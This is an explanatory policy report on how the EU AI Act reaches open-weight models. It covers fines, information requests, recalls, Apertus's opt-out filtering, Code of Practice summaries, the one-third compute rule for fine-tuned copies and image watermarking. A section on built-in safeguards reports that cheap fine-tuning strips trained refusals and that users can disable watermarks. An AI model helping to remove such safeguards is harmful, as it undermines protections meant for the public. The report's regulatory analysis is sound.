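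The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. Alibaba's revenue is around 1 trillion yuan (more than €100 billion), and it could face a fine of over €3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

Open weights make it easier for the AI Office to use its power to test models. To test a closed model, it needs access from the developer, but anyone can download Qwen and test it. The AI Office can also run the model without the developer's filters, as Concordia AI did. But the weights do not reveal the training data, so on copyright the AI Office still depends on what the developer is willing to disclose.

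The evaluation unit had only 36 staff for this work when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets them as a sign that the AI Office considered the time for preparation over. His firm represents model providers in Europe, so he had seen the earlier, more cooperative stage first-hand. By August the AI Office expected providers to have checked which rules applied to them, written their documentation and appointed a representative.

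Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to two groups (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had failed to answer informal questions about copyright.

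Virkkunen did not name any of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent would have fitted the description, because two weeks earlier AIAL had found no summary from any of the three. Several American and European companies would have fitted it too. At least one Chinese developer probably received a letter, since the Commission wrote to so many companies, but nobody has confirmed it.

AIAL added summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance to its list only after the letters went out, so pressure from Brussels may have worked. However, the list doubled in length over the same months, and AIAL may have found some summaries that were already online. Tencent's summary was due in July, when the company released the full Hy3.

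A developer that ignores a request is not fined immediately. The Commission can send a second request and, if the company still doesn't answer, fine it just for not answering. In early December, AIAL still described the AI Office's work on training summaries as an ongoing investigation.

If the letters did prompt DeepSeek to publish, its choice fits the cost comparison made earlier. A short summary takes little work to write, and a formal request makes enforcement more likely. DeepSeek sells access to its models and has European users, so it has business in Europe to lose. A poor summary may be the easiest way to keep that business, at least until the Commission decides how much detail it will insist on.

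### Recalling a file that people have copied

Antoine Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) doubts that the EU can do much to developers abroad. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, he argues that a company with no European office, no European revenue and no control over copies of its model has no reason to obey EU rules. He cites the precedent of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that refused to pay about €100 million in fines from European privacy regulators.

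He overstates the case by putting DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in this position. Alibaba runs data centres in Germany and works with Siemens, so it has real business that the Commission could threaten. DeepSeek and Moonshot both sell access to their models online. If either refused to pay a fine, the EU probably could not collect it, but it could threaten the company's European sales. His argument is strongest for a laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing.

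A recall would be the hardest order for any of them to carry out. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but has no separate definition for models. A company that sends back a model file can keep a copy, so recalling a model would have to mean getting people to stop using it.

Suppose the Commission found that an open model from Moonshot could help attackers break into power grids, and ordered Moonshot to recall it. Moonshot could block European customers from its own paid service within hours. It could also delete the model's page on Hugging Face, or close it to European visitors as Meta did with Llama. These steps would cut off people who get the model directly from Moonshot.

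Other users would have posted copies on their own pages. The Commission can order providers to recall a model, but Hugging Face is not the provider. Authorities might instead use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a host that learns of illegal content must act or risk liability. They would have to show that a recalled model counts as illegal content. Hugging Face has an office in Paris and strong reasons to cooperate. It could find exact copies by comparing fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and Hugging Face does not control ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models.

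Cloud companies are easier to deal with. Only a few of them serve most business customers, and they would be unlikely to keep selling a model the Commission had publicly declared dangerous. They may also face private lawsuits. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, ruling that song lyrics a model had memorised and could reproduce were infringing copies. If higher courts agree, a publisher might sue a German company for hosting a Chinese model that has memorised the publisher's books, without having to pursue the developer in China.

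The law applies to European companies that run the weights on their own computers, but these companies are hard to find because nobody has to register a download. A bank or hospital would probably stop using a recalled model once its lawyers heard about the recall, though the House Committee on Homeland Security warns that replacing a model can take months. A company that bought its software from someone else might not know that the order affected it, as Cursor's customers would not have known in March.

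A recall would have the least effect on the people it was meant to stop, because criminals would not delete their copies of a model on the EU's orders. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

People outside Europe might not notice the recall. Moonshot could block only Europeans from its download page and service, and cloud companies could remove the model only from their European data centres. They would have reason to act worldwide only if customers elsewhere shared the Commission's fears, or if treating Europe separately cost more than dropping the model everywhere.

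To win back its European customers, Moonshot could train its next release without the dangerous ability. If customers outside Europe did not miss that ability, it could publish the same version everywhere. The designer in Jakarta would then get a safer model because of a European order, although she would still have the old one on her disk.

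## Models built to meet EU rules: Apertus and the Code of Practice signatories

Copying makes a model harder to recall, but it can also spread the effects of a rule about training. If a developer leaves a newspaper's articles out of the training data, every copy of the model lacks them too, and no authority has to track the copies. No open-weight developer is known to have trained a second, less restricted model for use outside the EU.

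Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, is the best test of this argument so far. Its developers set out to meet the EU's data rules, although Switzerland is outside the EU and chose not to copy the AI Act. Anyone in any country may use the model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### How the team filtered its data

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. The larger version took about

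6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the Act, an open-source model of this size needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

Training data usually combines web crawls from many years. Developers who respect robots.txt files normally apply the version from the time of the crawl, so an article collected in 2015 stays in the data even if the newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2023. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied later opt-outs to older crawls. The team identified the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text, and fetched each site's robots.txt file from January 2025. It then went through all the crawls from 2013 to 2024 and deleted any text that those files barred AI crawlers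 from collecting. If a site had no file available, the team kept its text.

The team did not check where a publisher was based. It treated a newspaper in São Paulo that had blocked AI crawlers the same as one in Paris, regardless of Brazilian law on opt-outs. In this case, a European rule reached both publishers and users outside the EU.

The filter misses text that other sites have republished. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a large collection of educational web pages, and the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times fell by only about a quarter. Similarly, a novelist in Dublin who blocks AI crawlers on her own website cannot keep them off a fan site that quotes her chapters.

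To remove personal data, the Apertus team used software that recognises email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers by their format and replaces them with markers. It did not search for names or home addresses. The team left mathematical texts and code alone because the software raised too many false alarms there.

The team also tried to stop the model from memorising its training text. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Apertus was trained with the Goldfish objective, which skips about 2 per cent of these predictions. The model still processes the skipped tokens but is not trained to predict them, so when it starts to reproduce a passage, it has to guess at each gap and usually departs from the original. The software decides whether to skip a token based on the 50 tokens before it, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears.

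The team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and compared the continuation with the original. On average the overlap was about 18 per cent, roughly the same as for passages the model had never seen. But the model could reproduce large parts of 22 of the 10,672 passages, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Copies of these works on the web have different line breaks, which move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words that are hidden in another. Song lyrics also circulate in many slightly different versions, so the method might not have prevented the kind of memorisation that the Munich court ruled on in the GEMA case.

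The team published far more than the Act requires, including its code, scripts for rebuilding the training data, and earlier versions of the model saved during training. The OSAI Index, which records how open AI models are, links to the team's lists of websites that had blocked AI crawlers. A publisher can check these lists for its own site, which it cannot do for most other models.

### What the filters cost

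Respecting opt-outs removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages. Fan and colleagues, who all worked on Apertus too, tested the effect of such a loss by training small models with 1.5 billion weights. The model trained on every page averaged 42.5 per cent on ten general tests, and the one trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8. Removing another 1,158 news sites gave 42.6. The restricted model did worse on facts from tables and lists and was more easily misled by altered facts. Excluding large medical publishers also reduced medical knowledge. Larger models might lose more, and the experiment covered web pages rather than books.

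These results help the rule spread. In the earlier cost comparison, a second version was worth making only if it cost less than the business the EU version would lose abroad. If a model trained without opted-out pages is about as good, the developer has little business to lose and little reason to make a second version.

The results also show that a second version can cost less than the first. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and put excluded pages back only for the final 100 billion tokens, about 6 per cent of the total. A commercial developer could likewise share most of the training between two versions and add the opted-out medical texts only to the one sold outside Europe. So the claim that nobody trains twice depends partly on the excluded data having little value, and it is weakest for specialised models.

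A different filter reduced Apertus's performance more. For fine-tuning, the team used only data whose licences allowed redistribution and commercial use, which probably goes beyond what EU copyright law requires. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported an average loss of 5.8 per cent over 13 tests on the smaller model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 51 to 25 per cent under strict marking but only from 54 to 39 under looser marking, so part of the loss may be because the model became worse at following the answer format. A truthfulness score rose slightly. The team accepted the overall loss in order to develop an open model responsibly.

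Before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests. It averaged 58.9 per cent on factual knowledge, compared with 66.7 for Llama and 72.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. European rules cannot account for all of that difference, because the three teams also chose different data and training methods. For example, about 40 per cent of the Apertus data was not in English. After fine-tuning, Apertus was further behind in maths and programming, but the team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves other models at those tasks.

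### Why a Swiss team followed EU rules

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they designed the filters to comply with the data provisions of the AI Act "and similar regulations". EPFL also named Swiss data-protection and copyright law in its launch announcement, *Apertus*. Some of the filtering might therefore have happened without EU rules.

The Act may have applied to the Apertus team directly, since the team offered the weights to Europeans. But the Act might not have applied if a free release by public universities does not count as commercial activity. If it did apply, the team was obeying the law in Europe, and the de facto Brussels Effect was that everyone else got the same model. If it did not, the team followed EU rules voluntarily everywhere.

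Bradford's theory explains the behavior of companies that fear losing European sales. It fits Apertus badly, because the team gives the model away. Imanol Schlag, a project leader, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the aim was to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with private companies' best models. The users EPFL describes are mainly Swiss. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Neither user depends on access to the EU market. Swiss companies that build on Apertus and sell in the EU might want a compliant model, but EPFL gives no example of a customer who chose Apertus because it was compliant.

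The project's public aims are a better explanation. The universities wanted a model that public bodies could use with confidence, and EU law already set out much of what that required. Public developers in other countries could adopt the same rules without selling anything in Europe. A commercial developer that competes for customers on test scores would have less reason to accept the losses from the licence filter.

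In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio and is better at reasoning and following instructions. The Swiss AI Initiative's earlier home page, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The home page for version 1.5, *Open weights, open data, open science*, uses the heading "Responsible at Scale" and does not mention the Act. The team still promises to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorisation, so it may have changed only the wording.

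People outside Europe benefit from the filters only if they choose Apertus over less restricted models. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive.

### What signing the Code of Practice changed

Commercial developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no new obligations. Companies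 that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code of Practice. The Commission's later list has 21 full signatories, including Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which all publish some open-weight models. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and the Swiss AI Initiative, the partnership that developed Apertus, are not on the list either.

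Training-data summaries are one way to compare these companies, because the Act requires the summaries whether or not a developer has signed the Code. The table shows the grades AIAL had awarded by early December 2026, first for transparency and then for usefulness.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Gemma 4: C+, C | Gemini 3 Pro: C+, C |
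| OpenAI | Signed | GPT-OSS: no summary found | GPT-6 Astra: C+, D+ |
| Mistral | Signed | Mistral Large 3: C, C | None listed |
| Meta | Refused | Muse Glimmer: C, D+ | Muse Spark: C, D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | None listed | Grok 4.5: C, C |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not signed | Apertus: A, A+ | None |

Google and Meta disclosed about as much for their open models as for their closed ones. Google may have done so for convenience, since AIAL found in August that the company used a single document for the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family" despite significant differences in how it trained the models. OpenAI has published summaries for several closed models, but AIAL found none for its open-weight GPT-OSS. AIAL also lists summaries as missing for Mistral's open programming models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small.

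Signing seems to have made little difference to the quality of the summaries. xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, yet its summary earned a slightly higher grade for usefulness than OpenAI's. The best summaries mostly came from developers that also publish their training data, such as the Swiss AI Initiative and the French signatory Pleias, and so have little left to hide.

All 46 models on AIAL's list of missing summaries come from companies that signed the Code. This probably reflects where AIAL searched, because the list includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, even though AIAL had found no summaries for their models either.

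The prospect of fines may have had more effect than the Code. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing only brief descriptions of their data that fell far short of the Commission's template. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no proper summaries in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*. By the first week of enforcement in August, AIAL had found 39 summaries from across the industry.

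Many of the summaries lacked detail. AIAL complained that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, without saying whether it did. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so publishers could not tell which ones to block. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Publishers outside the EU can read these summaries too, but a vague summary gives publishers anywhere little to act on.

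AIAL had called the Apertus team's first summary a role model for implementing the Act. But in *Apertus v1.5*, it initially gave the new version's summary only a C and a C+, because the team said it had used crawlers without giving details. The grades have since risen to B+ and A+. AIAL also found that people had to give contact information to download the new weights from Hugging Face. The team could lose the open-source exemption if it collected this information for anything but security.

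### Which duties travel with a copy

Apertus and the signatories' models suggest a way of sorting the Act's duties by what happens to them when someone copies a model.

| Duty | Where its result is | What a user in Jakarta gets |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting opt-outs and other choices about training data | Inside the weights | The same filtered model as a user in Paris |
| Publishing a training summary and other documents | Beside the weights | A document to read, if she can find it |
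| Monitoring, reporting incidents and protecting the weights | With whoever runs or stores the model | Whatever her operator chooses to do |

Every copy of a model reflects the choices about data made when it was trained. The first Apertus respects opt-outs as they stood in January 2025, so a newspaper that began blocking AI crawlers a month later can at best have its articles left out of later models. Further training can also restore the excluded text, as experiments by Fan and colleagues showed.

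Personal data causes a similar problem. On the model's download page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative invites people to ask for the removal of their data. It cannot remove anything from copies already downloaded, so it plans to publish a filter that blocks the person's details in the model's output, and it advises users to download the filter's latest version every six months. According to the page, no filter is available yet. Once there is one, a woman in Milan who asks for deletion will be protected in Jakarta only if whoever runs the model there installs it.

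Public documents spread more easily than the weights, since people can read them without downloading the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, the training summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer publicly distributes the model. The Apertus team put its summary on Hugging Face with the weights, so people who download the model there can easily find it. Someone who gets only the weights, for example from a friend's disk, may not know the summary exists.

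The Code's documentation form separates information for companies that build on a model from information for the AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code*. Information given only to the authorities stays with them, so people outside Europe can benefit from it only if the authorities act on it and the developer then changes the model for everyone.

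Duties that depend on running the model are easier to meet for closed models than for open ones. OpenAI can monitor GPT-6 Astra for misuse because it hosts the model, but it can't monitor GPT-OSS on another company's machines. The developer of an open model above the systemic-risk threshold could still look for incidents in news reports or ask users to report them. But the Act would not require a hosting company in Singapore with no European customers to tell the developer about an attack.

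Protecting an open model's weights from theft matters only before release, when it can stop someone from taking a model the developer hasn't finished testing. Safety training, like the data choices, is part of every copy, though someone can later remove it.

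## Fine-tuned models: who answers for a changed copy

People who run an open-weight model often use a copy that someone other than the developer has changed. A hospital in Lyon might choose a version of DeepSeek-R1 that a start-up in Boston fine-tuned on medical questions. If that version gives dangerous answers that the original did not, the AI Office has to decide whether to write to DeepSeek, the start-up or neither.

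The AI Act's preamble says that fine-tuning can create a new model and limits the fine-tuner's duties to the change, but the Act doesn't state how big the change must be. MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* took this to cover anyone who alters a general-purpose model, in proportion to the alteration, whereas the Commission chose a much narrower rule.

### The one-third rule

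The European Commission (2025) regards someone who modifies a model as the provider of the changed model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses training compute as an indication of such a change, and a modifier probably becomes a provider if its training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The rule covers only people who change someone else's model. Orrick points out that a developer that keeps training its own model is still working on the same model, however much training it adds.

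DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold for changing it is about 1.1 × 10^24. Suppose the Boston start-up fine-tunes all the active weights on one billion tokens of medical text. That takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20

operations, or about one five-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the start-up would need about 4.9 trillion tokens. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, so at the same prices the start-up could spend almost $1.9 million before it became a provider.

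Because the number of weights is the same on both sides of the comparison, it cancels out. In practice, a modifier has to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer did to become the provider, whatever the model's size. The Commission wanted this result because a fixed threshold would have treated people who modify large models more harshly than people who modify small ones. But the threshold also rises as developers train on more text. The Commission's example of a small, heavily trained model used 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need more than 12 trillion, almost as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

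If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original took, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its general thresholds, which are 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other model.

| Original model | Operations in original training | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Fallback if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
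| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback threshold is lower in both cases. If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret, a modifier could have become a provider after training on about 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion, so developers who publish these figures spare the people who build on their models some legal risk. Oddly, a company could use more than 10^25 operations to change Llama, enough to bring a new model under the systemic-risk rules, and still fall below the one-third threshold.

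A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU. The usual open-source exemption should apply if the modifier meets the conditions. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the changed model poses systemic risk too, so the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen what such a large change would do.

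The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and left open whether it might change its approach. It does not appear to have done so. In May 2026 the web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown lists no change to the treatment of modifiers among the July 2026 amendments to the Act.

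### Below the threshold

Almost no fine-tuned model therefore has its own model provider, and the guidelines do not state who answers for the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original developer probably does. The developer has to keep its documentation up to date, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer anything. Orrick advises developers to demand reports, audit rights and compensation by contract. That may work for a company that rents out access to its model, but a developer of open weights often does not know who has modified its model, and a licence containing such demands might no longer count as open source.

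Orrick sees a possible exception in the Blue Guide for a company that puts the changed model on the market under its own name or trademark. This exception could cover most published changes, since people who publish a changed model usually rename it. The Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, which suggests that a new name is not enough. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), published eight months after the guidelines, still found the question ambiguous.

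The guidelines do not make clear whether a modifier must count several rounds of fine-tuning together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. With open weights, different people may do each round. Three companies that each added a fifth of the original computation would together pass one third, although none would alone.

### R1 1776: new answers from the same model

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original repeated Beijing's position, while the new version discussed the share price. Perplexity published the weights under the MIT licence.

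According to Perplexity's announcement, specialists identified about 300 censored topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them for the training. If each example ran to 2,000 tokens, the total was 80 million tokens, and the training took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^7) ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

operations. That is about one sixty-thousandth of the threshold for DeepSeek-V3. The threshold for R1 is slightly higher, because DeepSeek had trained it further. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before, so its abilities had hardly changed, but on some political subjects it gave a reader in Milan very different answers.

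On Orrick's reading, DeepSeek would still be responsible in the EU for R1 1776 as a model, unless releasing it under a new name made Perplexity the provider. It would be strange to hold DeepSeek responsible for answers that Chinese law discourages it from giving. Neither company has to publish anything about this model until August 2027, because DeepSeek released R1 and Perplexity released R1 1776 before August 2025. Even then, DeepSeek's summary would probably leave out Perplexity's 40,000 prompts.

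### The Chimera models: a change without training

TNG Technology Consulting, a German firm, made its first Chimera model by combining DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, with V3-0324, an updated DeepSeek-V3 that answers briefly. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how TNG took the expert groups, which hold most of the weights, from R1 and the rest from V3-0324. In TNG's tests, Chimera did about as well as R1 while producing about 40 per cent fewer tokens, which made it cheaper to run. By late May 2025 it was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting service.

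TNG did no training. In other experiments, the team averaged the parent models' weights, which takes about three operations per weight (two multiplications and an addition), or about 2 × 10^12 operations for 671 billion weights. Training the model on nine tokens would take roughly as many. The published Chimera needed even less arithmetic because TNG copied the expert groups whole.

The one-third test therefore gives a figure near zero for a merge. The work that turned V3 into R1 is hard to count as TNG's, because DeepSeek did it and the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model's life. A figure near zero makes sense for copyright, since TNG added no text and a training summary limited to its changes would be blank.

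The figure is misleading about behaviour. Klagges and colleagues mixed the parent models in different proportions, made every answer begin with the marker that opens R1's reasoning, and counted how often the model also produced the marker that closes it. The model usually produced the closing marker when the mixture was at least 50.4 per cent R1, and usually did not when the share was lower. Moving from 50 to 51 per cent R1 takes no extra computation, but it can determine whether the model behaves like a reasoning model.

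TNG Technology Consulting then released R1T2, which it built from three DeepSeek models. On the download page, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, TNG recommended that users in the EU assess their compliance with the AI Act or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The duties that began the next day fall on providers, so TNG asked more of ordinary users than the Act required. TNG did not change the weights for Europe, and users outside the EU could ignore the warning. BazaarLink, which resells access to models, records in *Deepseek R1t2 Chimera* that it retired R1T2 in May 2026, more than a year before DeepSeek has to publish anything about the older models R1T2 was built from.

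### How many changed copies there are

Nobody has an exact count of fine-tuned models. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from Qwen alone. Hugging Face held about 3.03 million public models by September 2026, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions*, but that total includes original models, abandoned experiments and models built for one task.

Original general-purpose models are far rarer. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might have been. Even ten times as many would make up about one in a thousand of the models on Hugging Face.

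*Studying AI Act Mentions* found relevant references to the Act on only 1,012 model pages, about one in 3,000. One owner argued that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training had taken fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure is a non-binding indication from the Commission, which the owner mistook for a legal limit. The study also cites earlier research in which only 37.8 per cent of models declared a licence that software could read. A company in Munich choosing a derivative may therefore struggle to find out whether it is allowed to use the model, let alone what data the last person trained it on.

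These figures show that few modified models have documents like those the Act requires from original developers. This is not evidence that modifiers are breaking the law, since most of them probably have no duties as model providers.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Further training can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, as the House Committee on Homeland Security warned about Zhipu's newest open model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) observe that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. They know of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. A developer therefore cannot promise the AI Office that its safeguards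 will still work in copies that others fine-tune.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. But those attempts used far less than 1 per cent of the original amount of training, and the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

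Choices about training data therefore last longer than trained refusals, but they are not permanent. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Another company could train it on 4 trillion more, taken from newspaper articles that were originally excluded, and stay below the one-third threshold. Copyright law would still apply to the company's copying, but the Commission's rule would not normally require it to publish a summary of the added data.

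### Whether computation is the right test

The European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive paperwork. Without it, a student who fine-tuned Qwen for a small business might need a copyright policy and a public training summary, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit could hardly supervise 100,000 Qwen derivatives. The Act has separate duties for finished products. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, although those duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

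This defence is convincing for the medical start-up, whose customers use a finished product. It is weaker for someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes only the weights, because there may be no finished product to regulate. Removing safeguards can take little compute and still affect public safety more than far more training on harmless text.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour directly. One of their methods scores the original model and the changed copy in four broad areas of ability, then adds up the sizes of the differences. If the scores went from 70, 60, 65 and 80 to 72, 60, 61 and 80, the distance would be 6. Regulators would have to decide how large a distance makes the copy a new model. But this method would probably miss R1 1776, whose abilities stayed about the same while its political answers changed.

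Their other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agreed on 80 per cent of the questions and chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, their similarity would be 0.6. This measure could detect the change in R1 1776, but only if the test included questions on subjects such as Taiwan. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores for general-purpose models because these scores depend less on the choice of questions. They accept that the amount of computation would be quicker and cheaper to check, but conclude that experiments would first have to show that it predicts changes in behaviour.

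*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) to look at the type of change instead. They count minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but extensive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and the removal of safeguards as substantial. Their test would catch dangerous changes that take little compute, but someone would have to decide where minor fine-tuning ends, which is harder than counting operations.

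The Commission could act against some of these changes under its present guidelines, because the one-third computation threshold is only indicative. If someone stripped the safeguards from a systemic-risk model, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the risk, even if it took little computation. The Commission's FAQ makes that argument harder, because under its wording modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. The argument would be most useful against a company like Perplexity, which has European customers to lose, and less useful against an anonymous uploader, who has none and whom the Commission might never identify.

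## Image generators: marking rules and the ban on sexual deepfakes

An image generator turns a written description into a picture or alters a picture that the user supplies. One EU rule requires a hidden mark that identifies AI-generated content, and another bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that hosts its own generator can check and mark every picture before the user sees it, but a developer of open weights can do this only if the download includes the mark or the safeguard.

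### What the marking duty covers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is the same as for model providers, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

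The marking duty applies to AI systems rather than models. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidelines only encourage developers of general-purpose models to build marking in. A developer that publishes only weights therefore has no marking duty for those weights. If it also supplies a program that lets users type a prompt and generate pictures, the duty probably applies, even under an open-source licence, because the weights and the program together form a working system.

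A company in Munich that builds a poster app on someone else's open weights is the provider of that app and has to mark the posters. It may have the same duty if it builds a generator only for its own staff, because the Act also covers systems a company puts into service for its own use.

### Three places to add a mark

| Where the mark is added | Who controls it | What happens on a private computer in Jakarta |
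|---|---|---|
| The hosted service | The company running the service | The mark is missing |
| The software around the model | Whoever runs the software | The mark appears unless the user turns it off or uses other software |
| The weights | The developer, until someone changes them | The mark appears in every picture the unchanged model makes |

A hosted service can attach a signed record to each picture, stating which system made it and when. The service signs the record with a secret key that stays on the company's servers, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A developer cannot safely put the secret key in a program that people download, because users could extract it and sign anything they liked. The record is also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot of the picture.

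A watermark is harder to lose because it is a faint pattern in the picture itself. The software around the model can add one after the model generates the picture. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, came with a script that added a watermark, but users could turn it off or run the weights in other software.

To make the mark part of the model, a developer has to change the weights. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published a method called Stable Signature, which fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture contains the same hidden string of 48 ones and zeros. Separate software reads the string. The fine-tuning also trains the decoder to keep its pictures close to those the unmodified decoder would produce,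 so that people don't notice the mark.

The detector has to allow for damage to the picture, but it must not flag ordinary photographs. In an unmarked photograph, each of the 48 digits has a one in two chance of matching. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, about 88 million of the 2^48 possible strings would pass, so the chance of a false alarm is

(8.8 × 10^7) ÷ (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 × 10^-7

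or about 31 false alarms in 100 million photographs. Accepting 38 matches would catch more damaged pictures, but false alarms would rise to about 3,100. In the researchers' tests, the method detected more than 90 per cent of pictures that had been cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

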